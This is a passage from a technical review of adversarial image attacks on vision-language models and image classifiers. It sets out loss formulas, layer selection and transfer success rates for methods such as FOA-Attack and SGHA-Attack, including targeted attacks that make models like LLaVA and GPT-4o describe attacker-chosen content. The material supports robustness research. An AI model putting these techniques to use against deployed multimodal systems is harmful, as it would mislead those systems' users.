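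Part of VEAttack's success on LLaVA may come from its general strength as an attack on the encoder, rather than from targeting the vectors that LLaVA uses. Mei and colleagues also tested it on CLIP's own classifier, which compares the class names with an output computed from the class token and never uses the final patch tokens. They attacked CLIP ViT-B/32 on twelve datasets with a budget of 4/255. Mean accuracy fell from 58.8% to 12.3% with a Euclidean loss on the class token, to 7.3% with VEAttack's cosine loss on the patch tokens, and to 1.3% with a loss that used the class names. The first two losses differ in their distance measure as well as their target, so we can't tell how much of the gap between them comes from the choice of tokens.

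### Why questions survive better than captions

VEAttack at 4/255 reduced scores by 94.5% on COCO captions, 75.7% on TextVQA (which asks about text in images) and 45.2% on VQAv2. These figures are averages over LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and OpenFlamingo-9B, all open models built on CLIP.

Mei and colleagues attribute the difference to how the language model distributes its attention. When LLaVA writes a caption, its output tokens give the image tokens an average attention of 0.10 and the instruction 0.35. On VQAv2, the figures are 0.08 and 0.47. The shift is in the expected direction, but a fall from 0.10 to 0.08 seems small for such a large difference in damage. The scoring must also play a part, because many VQAv2 questions have a yes-or-no answer. A model that gets no useful information from the image still answers some of them correctly, whereas its captions score close to zero.

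The same group developed a third explanation in a follow-up, *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They observed that a loss which only pushes features away from their original position tends to concentrate on a few tokens. Those tokens carry particular attributes of the image, so the model can still correctly answer a question about a different attribute. In one failure case from the VEAttack experiments, LLaVA could still name the brand of a monitor.

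They also masked some of the patch tokens and found that the model kept much of its ability with half of them gone, and kept more when the remaining tokens were the ones the class token attended to most. This result is hard to reconcile with the two propositions, which count all displacement alike, because a large change in redundant tokens may do the model little harm. It also conflicts with the second proposition's assumption that attention is nearly uniform.

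PA-Attack changes the loss in two ways. First, it gives the features somewhere to go. The researchers compute patch tokens for a separate collection of images, group the images by K-means clustering (which sorts vectors into groups around their averages) and average the features within each group to form prototypes. The attack then pushes the patch tokens away from the original and towards the prototype least similar to it. If z_j and z′_j are the clean and adversarial versions of patch token j, and p_j is the corresponding part of the prototype, the attack solves

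maximise (1/n) Σ_j w_j · [ −cos(z_j, z′_j) + λ · cos(z′_j, p_j) ]

Second, the weight w_j is larger for patches that the class token attends to more strongly in the encoder's middle layer. These attention patterns shift as the image changes, so the attack recomputes the weights once, partway through. Across tasks and models, PA-Attack lowered scores by 75.1% on average. However, it is untargeted and assumes the attacker has the victim's encoder.

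### VT-Attack: tokens, clusters and captions

VEAttack had a predecessor that treated the patch tokens as a structured set. VT-Attack, which Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Break the Visual Perception*, adds up three losses and maximises the sum:

- The feature loss is the distance between each patch token and its clean version, measured by K-L divergence or mean squared error.
- The relation loss starts from K-means clusters of the clean patch tokens. Tokens from one object or region tend to share a cluster. The attack pushes each token away from the centre of the cluster to which it originally belonged.
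- The semantics loss pushes the class token away from CLIP's embedding of a caption of the image.

The relation loss addresses a weakness in the feature loss, which can move a token far from its old position but still leave it near its old cluster, where it still indicates roughly the same part of the scene. Two-dimensional plots of the tokens show this happening when the feature loss is used alone.

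Wang and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 1,000 steps, with each victim's own encoder as the surrogate. Their score is 100 times the CLIP similarity between the clean photograph and the victim's caption for the adversarial version. Unlike the CLIP score in targeted studies, this one compares an image with a text, and lower values mean a stronger attack. The table gives five of the eight victims.

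| Loss | LLaVA | Otter | OpenFlamingo | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31.94 | 30.87 | 31.95 | 30.44 | 31.07 |
| Semantics (class token) | 22.81 | 19.26 | 19.10 | 21.14 | 20.52 |
| Feature | 20.83 | 18.58 | 17.98 | 21.01 | 20.45 |
| Relation | 20.58 | 17.78 | 17.84 | 20.76 | 20.82 |
| All three | 20.33 | 16.76 | 17.48 | 20.32 | 20.47 |

The two patch-token losses did about two points better than the class-token loss on LLaVA. On BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP the difference almost disappeared, and on InstructBLIP the relation loss did slightly worse than the class-token loss. Both models have a Q-Former, which reads the class token along with the patch tokens, so an attack on the class token affects an input they use.

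One of VEAttack's tests fits this pattern. On MiniGPT-4, another model with a Q-Former, the class-token version of AttackVLM lowered the caption score to 5.4, while VEAttack lowered it only to 10.0, according to the paper's table. (The text gives 13.7 for VEAttack, which would make the difference larger.) On mPLUG-Owl2, whose developers trained its encoder further, VEAttack did clearly better, with a score of 40.4 against 71.6. The case for the patch tokens is thus strongest for victims that, like LLaVA, pass on only the patch tokens.

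Caption scores may also understate what patch tokens contribute. Wang and colleagues checked Otter's answers by hand on three kinds of prompt. For captions, the attack succeeded 86.0% of the time with the semantics loss and 88.4% with the feature loss. For short questions, such as whether there is a pen in the image, the rates were 31.5% and 69.8%. Pushing the class token away from a caption mostly spoils what the caption mentions, but a question can be about anything in the picture.

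The feature and relation losses succeeded less often on complex images, with complexity measured by the number of segments that a segmentation model found. The semantics loss's one advantage was that it showed no such decline, perhaps because a short caption can describe even a crowded scene.

The attacks on patch tokens also lowered the probability LLaVA assigned to its own answers. Perplexity, which rises as that probability falls, went from 1.7 on clean images to 2.2 with the semantics loss and 4.3 with the feature loss. A defender might be able to use this rise to detect attacks on LLaVA, but the increases on BLIP-2 were small, and the semantics loss caused the largest.

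The best way to disturb the patch tokens depends on the task and budget. In Mei and colleagues' comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B, VEAttack cut the caption score to 10.8 at 2/255, while VT-Attack cut it only to 50.8 despite using ten times as many steps. On VQAv2 at 4/255, VT-Attack did better, cutting accuracy to 21.4% compared with 38.4% for VEAttack. The K-L loss also overtook the cosine loss on VQAv2 at 4/255, so the choice of distance may explain part of the reversal.

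### Targeted attacks: which patch should match which?

An untargeted attack can compare each patch token with its own clean version, since both come from the same place in the same photograph. A targeted attack has to make the photograph's tokens resemble those of another picture, where objects are in different places. If the target shows an aeroplane above a runway and the photograph has a dog at the bottom, matching tokens by position pairs the dog's tokens with the runway's.

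*Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* solves this by ignoring position. For each surrogate encoder, its method, FOA-Attack, uses K-means to group the patch tokens of the adversarial image into a few clusters, and does the same for the target image. The cluster centres represent the main regions of each image. FOA-Attack then matches the two sets of centres by optimal transport, a method for moving a quantity from one set of places to another at the least total cost.

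With n clusters on each side, every cluster holds a share of 1/n. The cost of matching adversarial cluster a with target cluster b is one minus their cosine similarity:

C_ab = 1 − cos(x_a, y_b)

The transport plan π_ab states how much of a's share goes to b. Each adversarial cluster must send out exactly its share, and each target cluster must receive exactly its own. To find the plan, the attack uses the Sinkhorn algorithm, which starts from the weights exp(−C_ab/0.1) and alternately rescales the rows and columns until both sets of sums are right. With this setting, a pair that costs 0.1 more than another starts with only 37% of its weight, so good matches dominate. The local loss is the total cost of the plan, and FOA-Attack adds it to the usual loss on the class token:

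L = [1 − cos(class tokens)] + 0.2 · Σ_ab C_ab · π_ab

The weight of 0.2 makes the patch tokens a supplement. Larger weights slightly reduced success in the paper's tests.

In tests on open models with three CLIP surrogates, FOA-Attack succeeded on 79.6% of images against LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 68.3% for M-Attack. Against Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rates were 70.7% and 52.6%. These results are better evidence on transfer than VEAttack's because the tests are cross-encoder. But besides using patch tokens, FOA-Attack also differs from M-Attack by shifting weight during the attack towards surrogates whose loss is falling slowly.

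Unlike M-Attack, FOA-Attack also makes a second attempt, starting with three clusters and trying again with five if the attack fails. In a test on 100 images against GPT-4o, M-Attack succeeded on 73, FOA-Attack with three clusters on 76, and FOA-Attack with the second attempt on 81. Retrying therefore accounted for five of the eight extra successes, and it might have helped M-Attack too. Removing the local loss from the full method reduced successes by five, and removing the class-token loss reduced them by three. With 100 images, differences of this size could easily be chance.

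The advantage also shrank in a later comparison where all methods used the same, larger set of five surrogates. FOA-Attack averaged 63.4% over six open models and M-Attack averaged 59.2%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B the two were nearly equal, at 57.5% and 56.9%.

### The problem of forced pairs

That comparison comes from FOA-Attack's successor, IAU-FOA, which mostly the same researchers published in 2026 as *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They object to the exact shares in the original method. Suppose the photograph has a cluster for open sky and the target shows a pizza on a kitchen table. Nothing in the target resembles sky, but the sky cluster must still send its full share somewhere. The loss then pulls it towards whichever target cluster is closest or has room left. Any resemblance between the two may exist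 only in the surrogate, so following it could make the image fit the surrogate without helping on other models.

IAU-FOA replaces the exact shares with penalties for departing from them, an approach known as unbalanced transport, and makes the penalty depend on how well a cluster matches. The confidence r_i of adversarial cluster i is its highest cosine similarity to any target cluster, divided by the average of these values over all clusters. It determines an exponent:

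φ_i = 0.2·r_i / (0.2·r_i + 0.1)

A cluster of average confidence has φ = 0.67, one with half the average has 0.5, and one with one and a half times the average has 0.75. Working through the algorithm's last update shows what the exponent does. The share that cluster i finally sends is

(1/n)^φ_i · m_i^(1 − φ_i)

where m_i is the amount it would send if only the costs and the target side's scaling mattered. At φ = 1 the cluster sends exactly 1/n, as in FOA-Attack. As φ falls, a cluster with poor matches can send less. Target clusters have softened shares too, but the same φ of 0.67 applies to all of them. The attack then rescales the whole plan to a total of one, so weight given up by weak matches passes to stronger ones, and it holds the plan fixed while computing the gradient.

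The ablation supports the objection only in part. Averaged over three commercial models, with 100 image pairs each, success was:

| Local loss on the patch tokens | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 70.3% |
| Exact shares | 82.3% |
| Softened shares, same penalty for all clusters | 82.0% |
| Softened shares, penalty set by confidence | 86.0% |

Softening the shares for every cluster did not help, which suggests that forced pairs are not a serious obstacle. The confidence-based version gained about four points, a modest difference on a sample of this size, while using any local loss added twelve points. The paper's evidence for using patch tokens is therefore much stronger than its evidence on how to match them.

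The new method also gives the local loss a weight of 2.0, up from 0.2 in FOA-Attack. The two weights are roughly comparable because both methods scale their transport plans to a total of one. The new method uses ten clusters instead of three or five, and it adds DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions, and a small InternVL3 model to the three CLIP surrogates. Any of these changes could explain why the patch tokens contribute more here than in the original ablation.

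IAU-FOA has a theorem on transfer, but it concerns exact shares and compares them with spreading each cluster's share evenly over all the target clusters. It also assumes that each adversarial cluster has one true counterpart in the target, which contradicts the objection to forced pairs. Even under that assumption, with ten clusters and the method's settings, the theorem applies only if the cosine similarity of every wrong match is at least 0.26 lower than that of the right one.

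A faster way to avoid bad matches is to drop them. PRAF-Attack, from *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), compares patches position by position but counts only the 60% that currently resemble their counterparts most, or 153 patches in a grid of 256. The selection changes as the image does and takes very little computation. Optimal transport is slower. In the FOA-Attack paper's timings on 100 images, M-Attack took 90 minutes, while FOA-Attack took 113 with three clusters and 217 with the second attempt. Speed matters for PRAF-Attack because it matches patch tokens at several depths of each surrogate. However, it still compares patches only at matching positions. If the target's main object lies where the photograph has nothing similar, the loss will probably leave those patches out, and the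 attack must rely on its class-token losses to bring the object in.

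## What research on image classifiers found about attacking intermediate layers

The idea of attacking several depths of a network, as PRAF-Attack does, is older than vision-language models. Researchers developed it on image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. Most of these were convolutional networks, whose intermediate layers each output a feature map, a grid with a vector of numbers at each position. The last layer turns the final features into logits, one score per label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest logit. An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim model picks any wrong label.

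### Why the loss moved inwards

The ordinary attack on a classifier lowers the surrogate's probability for the correct label. It nearly always fools the surrogate but often fails on other models. In *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) ran a standard version with momentum on Inception-v3. The images fooled Inception-v3 every time, but fooled its successor Inception-v4 only 41.6% of the time and ResNet-152 only 29.7%.

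The usual explanation is that an attack on the label can overfit to one network by exploiting the particular way its last layers learned to combine features. Middle layers hold features of objects that any good classifier needs, so disrupting them should also affect other networks. The first layers are also similar across networks, but they detect simple patterns that have little influence on the label.

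Tests at different depths support this. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that attacks on the deep layers of Inception-v3 worked best on Inception-v3 itself, while attacks on its middle layers transferred best to other networks. Wang, Guo and colleagues also got their best transfer by attacking middle layers, in both Inception-v3 and VGG-16.

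Another reason to attack intermediate layers is that the disturbance can be larger there. The budget limits how much the pixels can change, but a change within that budget can grow a great deal by an intermediate layer without becoming more visible. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) notes that a larger disturbance in the middle layers generally goes with higher transfer.

### Enlarging an existing perturbation

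The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA), which Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, introduced, makes direct use of that room. It has two stages. First, any ordinary attack produces an adversarial image x′. If F_l(x) stands for the features at layer l, the effect of this first attack at that layer is

Δ′ = F_l(x′) − F_l(x)

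ILA treats Δ′ as a guide. It starts again from the clean image and solves

maximise ( F_l(x + δ) − F_l(x) ) · Δ′, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The dot product grows when the new disturbance points the same way as the guide and when it gets larger, so the attack can accept a slightly worse match in direction to make the disturbance much larger. A second version, which sets this trade-off with an explicit weight, did about one point better, but the best weight differed from model to model.

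The main tests used CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, with a ResNet18 as the surrogate. After 20 steps of a basic iterative attack, three other networks classified 44–59% of the images correctly. When ILA replaced that attack for the last ten steps, they classified 28–36% correctly.

Huang and colleagues could also choose the layer without using any victim model. They ran ILA on each layer in turn and measured how much more the result disturbed the whole network than the guide had. The last layer that produced a peak in this measure was usually the best or nearly the best for transfer.

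Huang and colleagues explain why the final layers do worse by the shape of the decision boundary rather than by labels. ILA in effect replaces the boundary between right and wrong answers with a flat surface perpendicular to the guide. This approximation improves with depth because fewer nonlinear steps remain before the output. With depth, the guide also comes closer to the direction that fools many networks at once. At the very end, however, the surrogate's boundary is exactly flat, while the boundary that many networks share probably isn't. To test this explanation, they inserted three extra layers before the output of a ResNet18. Transfer from the late layers fell off faster when the added layers were purely linear than when nonlinear steps separated them.

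ILA depends heavily on its guide. If the first attack mainly changed features peculiar to the surrogate, ILA enlarges those changes. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) add in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* that the enlarged disturbance inevitably drifts away from the guide, which can weaken the attack. Their method, ILPD, optimizes the disturbance for both a good direction and a large size in a single stage.

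### Flattening a feature map

Dispersion reduction needs neither a guide nor a label. Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, started from an analogy with contrast: if an image with very low contrast is hard to read, a feature map with very little variation should be too. The attack therefore minimises the standard deviation of all the numbers in one feature map:

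minimise Std( F_k(x + δ) ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Lu and colleagues support this with a simplified network in which the correct label's logit is a weighted sum of the features, y = w · a. A small step that reduces the standard deviation moves every feature towards the average. Up to a positive constant, it changes the logit by

−α · Cov(w, a) / Std(a)

where α is the size of the step. In a correctly classified image, the features that support the label should be unusually active, so the covariance is positive and the logit falls.

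The argument doesn't account for the other logits, though. Suppose every feature moves the same fraction of the way to the average. If the weights for each label add up to the same total, all the logits shrink together and their ranking doesn't change until the features are completely flat. Real networks are nonlinear and a real attack flattens features unevenly, so the evidence for the method has to come from its results.

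Those results matter here because the attacked models performed different tasks from the surrogate. Lu and colleagues computed adversarial images on ordinary classifiers, with a budget of 16/255, and tested them on object detection and segmentation networks. Dispersion reduction lowered the average detection score to 12.8, compared with 16.7 for the best competing attack, and the segmentation score to 20.0, compared with 25.9. When they tested 100 images on the 2019 version of Google Cloud Vision, 23% kept the label of the clean version under dispersion reduction, compared with 39% under the strongest competing attack on the same VGG-16 surrogate.

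As in the classifier tests, attacking the middle layers worked best. Lu and colleagues suggest that the limit on perturbation size restricts how much an attack can reduce variation in the first layers' outputs, and that the last layers' outputs vary too little to begin with.

### Weighting features by their effect on the label

Dispersion reduction treats all features alike, and so does an attack that simply maximises the distance between clean and adversarial features. Wang, Guo and colleagues argue that such attacks waste effort on features peculiar to the surrogate. Their Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) gives each feature f_j a weight w_j and solves

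minimise Σ_j w_j · f_j(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

To compute the weights, the attacker makes 30 copies of the clean image, blanks out a random 30% of the pixels in each, and computes the gradient of the correct label's logit with respect to the features. The weights are the sum of the 30 gradients, scaled to length one. The attack pushes down features with positive weights, which support the correct label, and pushes up features with negative weights, which count against it.

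The following invented example has three features and only two masked copies.

| | Dog's ear | Quirk of the surrogate | Sign of a cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean value | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient, first copy | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Gradient, second copy | 0.7 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Final weight | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Value after change A | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Value after change B | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The gradients add up to (1.6, 0, −1.2), and dividing by this vector's length, 2, gives the weights (0.8, 0, −0.6). The clean image has a loss of 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. Changes A and B both move the features by a Euclidean distance of 5, so an unweighted distance loss is the same for both. Under FIA's loss, A still scores 2.6, while B scores 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 − 0.6 × 5 = −2.2 and is clearly better.

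The averaging matters because the first copy alone would give the quirk almost as much weight as the ear. In Wang, Guo and colleagues' ablation, averaged gradients beat both the raw gradient of the clean image and an unweighted distance by a wide margin. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, FIA fooled Inception-v4 on 83.5% of images, compared with 60.3% for an unweighted distance. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, it fooled every ordinarily trained victim model more than 90% of the time.

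Zhang and colleagues object that gradients can saturate. Once a network is confident, a little more or less of an important feature hardly changes the logit, so the gradient understates how much the feature matters. Their Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) therefore follows the logit from a black image to the photograph and credits each feature with its share of the rise. If f_j⁰ is the feature's value for the black image and y the correct label's logit, the share is approximately

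A_j ≈ ( f_j(x) − f_j⁰ ) · (1/n) Σ_m ∂y/∂f_j, evaluated at the image (m/n) · x

m runs from 1 to n, and each step is a brighter version of the photograph than the last. The formula assumes that along this path the gradients before the chosen layer are uncorrelated with those after it. Without this assumption, the attacker would have to compute a separate gradient for every feature, nearly a million at each step.

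The attack lowers the total of these shares. Zhang and colleagues also tried emphasising large shares, small shares, or only the positive or negative ones, but treating all shares equally worked best. With equal treatment, f_j⁰ is a constant that drops out of the optimisation, leaving the same form as FIA, in which each feature is multiplied by a fixed weight. The two methods then differ mainly in the images over which they average the gradient, since NAA uses dimmed copies and FIA uses copies with missing pixels.

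Inception-v4 misclassified 85.0% of NAA's images and 83.2% of FIA's. The difference was larger on networks trained on adversarial images. One such version of Inception-v3 misclassified 50.5% of NAA's images and 36.1% of FIA's.

### How these methods stand in 2026

Such figures come from each method's inventors, who also chose which methods to compare it with. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred attacks under shared settings. Unless a method required otherwise, they generated 1,000 adversarial images on a ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The averages below cover ResNet-50, three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences.

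| Attack | What it changes | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Nothing: label loss with momentum | 38.3% |
| ILA | Loss at one layer, with a guide | 37.7% |
| FIA | Weighted feature loss | 38.6% |
| NAA | Weighted feature loss | 40.5% |
| ILPD | Mixes clean and adversarial features | 63.3% |
| P2FA | Perturbs important features repeatedly | 69.3% |
| BFA | Weighted feature loss, revised weights | 71.6% |
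| DIM | Resizes and pads the input at random | 49.6% |
| OPS | Random changes to input and perturbation | 91.2% |

The three older intermediate-layer methods, ILA, FIA and NAA, perform about as well as the plain attack that they once beat easily. Part of the reason may be that their original tests used only convolutional networks as victim models. The choice of surrogate may matter too, since FIA did best from VGG-16, a smaller network than most, and the best layer has to be found again for each architecture.

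The newer feature attacks perform far better, so the benchmark isn't evidence against attacking features in general. BFA keeps FIA's general design but computes the weights from images produced during an attack, to play down features that matter only to the surrogate. It also treats supporting and opposing features separately. Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that the choice of weights is crucial.

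Even so, the strongest attack in the table changes the input and keeps the label loss. Even DIM, which only resizes and pads the image, beats ILA, FIA and NAA. M-Attack's crops had a similar effect on vision-language models. The benchmark doesn't combine methods of different types, but combining them can help. Wang, Guo and colleagues added input transformations to FIA and gained roughly one to ten points on most ordinary victim models.

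The benchmark also criticises unfair comparisons. Many papers test a new attack only against weak or unrelated baselines, and several later methods do no better than earlier ones they were not compared with.

### Vision transformers

Researchers first adapted attacks to vision transformers by changing how the gradient is handled. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* (2023) introduced Token Gradient Regularization (TGR), which keeps the ordinary label loss but reduces the gradient's variance in every block during backpropagation. According to *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (2024), TGR acts on the gradients of the attention step, of the queries, keys and values inside it, and of the feed-forward network. In each place, it scales the gradient down and removes the most extreme token gradients.

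The reasoning is that a few tokens with huge gradients would otherwise dominate the update, and those gradients are likely to be specific to the surrogate. Zhao, Li and colleagues later saw similar spikes in M-Attack's gradients.

In the 2026 benchmark, with a vision transformer as the surrogate, TGR averaged 61.7%. A successor, ATT, which adjusts the scaling separately for each layer, reached 63.9%. FDAP, which resembles dispersion reduction because it reduces the diversity of features in the middle layers, scored 48.4%, the second-lowest result among ten transformer attacks.

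*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, ICCV 2025) returns to feature losses and drops the label. Its surrogates, DINO and MAE, are transformers trained on unlabeled images. DINO learned to give matching outputs for different views of the same picture, and MAE learned to reconstruct hidden patches. Wu and colleagues expected DINO's features to capture overall shape and MAE's to capture local texture, so that attacking both would do more damage than attacking either alone.

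The method, dSVA, doesn't optimise each image separately. It trains a second network, a generator, which afterwards produces a perturbation for any photograph in one pass. For each surrogate, training solves

minimise cos( s ⊙ F(x), s ⊙ F(x + δ) )

F is a set of vectors from one layer, s gives each patch a weight, and ⊙ multiplies the two patch by patch. The weight is the class token's attention to the patch, which replaces FIA's label gradient. The two surrogates count equally in the final loss.

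F can also be the queries, keys or values that each token produces inside an attention step, instead of the tokens that a block outputs. Queries and keys determine which tokens attend to which, and the step then mixes the values. Losses on the block's output tokens transferred worst, most clearly for MAE. Keys worked best for DINO and queries for MAE.

The best layer to attack was also later in these transformers than in convolutional networks, where the rule was to attack the middle. Transfer tended to rise with depth through most of the network and then dropped at the last layer, so Wu and colleagues used the one before it.

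With a budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale, dSVA fooled twelve victim models 79.5% of the time on average. DINO alone reached 65.1% and MAE alone 66.4%, which supports the idea that their features complement each other. ATT and TGR, which used an ordinary transformer trained on labelled images, reached 54.8% and 48.7%, but they optimise each image separately instead of training a generator as dSVA does. CDA, an older generator method trained against the same transformer, averaged 75.6%, so most of dSVA's lead over ATT and TGR could come from the generator. On three of the transformer victims, Swin-B, MaxViT and PiT-B, ATT came within about two points of dSVA.

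dSVA did less well in the 2026 benchmark, where it averaged 58.5%, behind CDA at 69.6% and a method called LTP at 75.1%. But LTP, the best generator method in the benchmark, also attacks features, since it trains its generator to maximise the distance between clean and adversarial feature maps.

### What changes when the surrogate is an encoder

FIA and NAA both compute their weights from the gradient of a label's logit. These weights are undefined for an encoder such as CLIP's or SigLIP's, which has no classifier head. An attacker could use the similarity to a caption instead, but those weights would favour whatever the caption mentions, as VT-Attack's caption-based loss did. Attention can also supply weights, as in dSVA and PA-Attack, but it may not improve transfer. When Wu and colleagues applied attention weights to an ordinary labelled transformer, transfer got worse.

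ILA and dispersion reduction are easier to adapt to vision-language models. ILA needs a guide from a first attack, which could be an attack on the pooled output. Dispersion reduction needs only a feature map. However, neither was designed to make the victim model report content the attacker chose, and success in untargeted attacks is weak evidence of success in targeted ones. In the 2026 benchmark, an attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image had an average success rate of 74.0% when any wrong label counted, but 23.6% when the victim had to give a particular label, even though the attacker used 300 steps instead of ten.

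Even measuring transfer requires labels. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the most common measure, the fooling rate, as the share of images that fool the victim among those that already fool the surrogate. An attack on an encoder only moves its features by some distance, and no natural threshold determines when the encoder counts as fooled.

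The argument against attacking the last layer also needs revision for encoders. A classifier's last layer outputs scores for one particular list of labels. An encoder's final output is a feature that its developers trained to be useful for many purposes, so it should be less specialised than those scores. It may still be somewhat specialised. DINO and MAE are also trained without labels, yet transfer dropped at their last layer, perhaps because that layer is fitted to the training task.

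A change to a classifier's intermediate features matters only if it persists through the remaining layers and alters the label. A vision-language model may take features from earlier layers of its image encoder, as LLaVA and Qwen3-VL do. LLaVA doesn't use the output of the encoder's last block, so its language model receives disturbances that the block would have removed, but not those that first appear there.

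## The case for intermediate blocks of CLIP, SigLIP and EVA encoders

An image can match a target at the encoder's final output for reasons specific to the surrogate, as MF-it's images did. Such surrogate-specific matches should be harder to achieve if the image must also match the target after several earlier blocks, because it then has to resemble a real picture of the target at each stage of processing. If other encoders build up their representations in a similar order, the image should also transfer better. SGHA-Attack (Wang et al., February 2026) applies this idea to vision-language models.

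### Matching the target at three depths

The attacker starts from a target sentence, generates a set of pictures with a text-to-image model, and keeps the five whose pooled outputs are most similar to the sentence. Wang and colleagues weight these pictures to favour the most similar ones, but with their settings a picture with a cosine similarity of 0.35 gets only 2% more weight than one with 0.25, so the target is close to a plain average of the five.

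Write c_l for the adversarial image's class token after block l, and p_l for the average of its patch tokens there. Let ĉ_l and p̂_l be the same two vectors averaged over the target pictures, and D be one minus the cosine similarity. The main loss is

L_feat = Σ_l [ D(c_l, ĉ_l) + 0.7 · D(p_l, p̂_l) ]

Averaging the patch tokens avoids having to decide which patch should match which. FOA-Attack with a single cluster per image would do nearly the same. But an average constrains the individual patches only loosely.

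A second loss compares the image with the target sentence at the same depths. Let e_l be the vector of the text encoder's end-of-sentence token at the corresponding depth, and let W and P be the matrices with which CLIP projects its final image and text vectors into their shared space:

L_mid = Σ_l D( c_l · W, e_l · P )

CLIP's training compared only the final image and text vectors, so nothing in it made the projected class token after block 7 resemble a sentence's representation partway through the text encoder. The case for this loss therefore depends on its results.

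The last two losses act on the pooled output. L_txt is MF-it's loss, which matches the image to the sentence, and L_anc is MF-ii's loss with five pictures instead of one. With CLIP ViT-B/32 as the surrogate, the attack minimises

L_txt + L_anc + 1.5 · L_feat + 2.5 · L_mid

Wang and colleagues searched for the best blocks in a 12-block encoder, with UniDiffuser as the victim. Several blocks together did better than any single block, and three did best. Spaced blocks from the second half worked better than the deepest consecutive blocks, and {7, 9, 11} worked best. One likely reason is that each block adds its output to its input, so neighbouring blocks hold similar vectors and three in a row impose much the same constraint three times. Wang and colleagues applied the same pattern to larger encoders, using {14, 18, 22} of the 24 blocks in ViT-L and {23, 30, 37} of about 40 in ViT-g. It beat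 the other selections they tried on LLaVA and BLIP-2.

With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 steps, SGHA-Attack made UniDiffuser, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA describe the target content on 89–96% of images, compared with 61–84% for MF-ii. On LLaVA-NeXT, the rates were 73.4% for SGHA-Attack and 15.6% for MF-ii. SGHA-Attack took 6.6 seconds per image and MF-ii took 2.9. Wang and colleagues also report gains on commercial systems from combining SGHA-Attack with M-Attack.

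They describe the open models as black-box victims, but the tests seem to have used the victims' own encoders as surrogates. Their standard surrogate, CLIP ViT-B/32, is the encoder inside UniDiffuser, and they chose separate blocks for the ViT-L in LLaVA and the ViT-g in BLIP-2. The three victims with EVA-CLIP also had almost identical rates, between 94.7% and 95.7%. These results are therefore weak evidence that intermediate features have more in common across encoders.

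The images also don't withstand much processing. JPEG compression at quality 75 cut targeted success from 96.4% to 38.1% on LLaVA and from 94.7% to 27.4% on BLIP-2. MF-ii lost even more, falling to 11.4% and 12.4%. Matching several depths thus makes the perturbation somewhat more robust, but Wang and colleagues' description of a "robust semantic skeleton" seems too strong, since ordinary compression removes most of the effect.

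### Separating depth from the type of target

SGHA-Attack differs from MF-it in two ways. It uses pictures as well as the sentence, and intermediate blocks as well as the final output. The ablation helps separate the effects of these two changes. Every row below includes the final text loss, L_txt, and the figures are targeted success rates.

| Added to the final text loss | UniDiffuser | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
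|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.2% | 70.6% | 27.6% |
| Pictures at the final output | 83.2% | 83.3% | 66.1% |
| Sentence at intermediate blocks | 78.2% | 83.3% | 62.6% |
| Pictures at intermediate blocks | 84.9% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| Pictures at both | 88.8% | 95.7% | 96.2% |
| Pictures at both, sentence at intermediate blocks | 89.4% | 94.7% | 96.4% |

Adding pictures at the final output, without changing the depth, raised success by 35, 13 and 39 points. A large part of SGHA-Attack's lead over MF-it therefore comes from the added pictures rather than from intermediate blocks. Moving the pictures from the final output to intermediate blocks added another 1.7, 9.0 and 26.8 points, so depth made little difference on UniDiffuser but a large one on LLaVA.

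The sentence at intermediate blocks helped when it was the only addition, but made little difference once the pictures were included. Adding it to pictures at both depths changed the three rates by +0.6, −1.0 and +0.2 points. With 1,000 images, differences of that size could be chance, so this step seems unnecessary even though it is the most elaborate part of the method.

The comparison of depths is imperfect because the loss weights also differ. With ViT-B/32, L_anc has the same weight as the text loss, while L_feat, summed over three blocks and two kinds of token, has more than seven times that weight, so the text loss has much less influence. This alone could improve transfer, since matching a sentence transfers poorly. MF-ii, which uses no text loss and only one picture, provides a rough check. It reached 61.0% on LLaVA, slightly less than L_txt and L_anc together and far below the 92.9%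 with intermediate blocks. The smaller influence of the text loss is therefore unlikely to explain the gain on LLaVA, although it might explain the 1.7-point gain on UniDiffuser.

### Why LLaVA gains most

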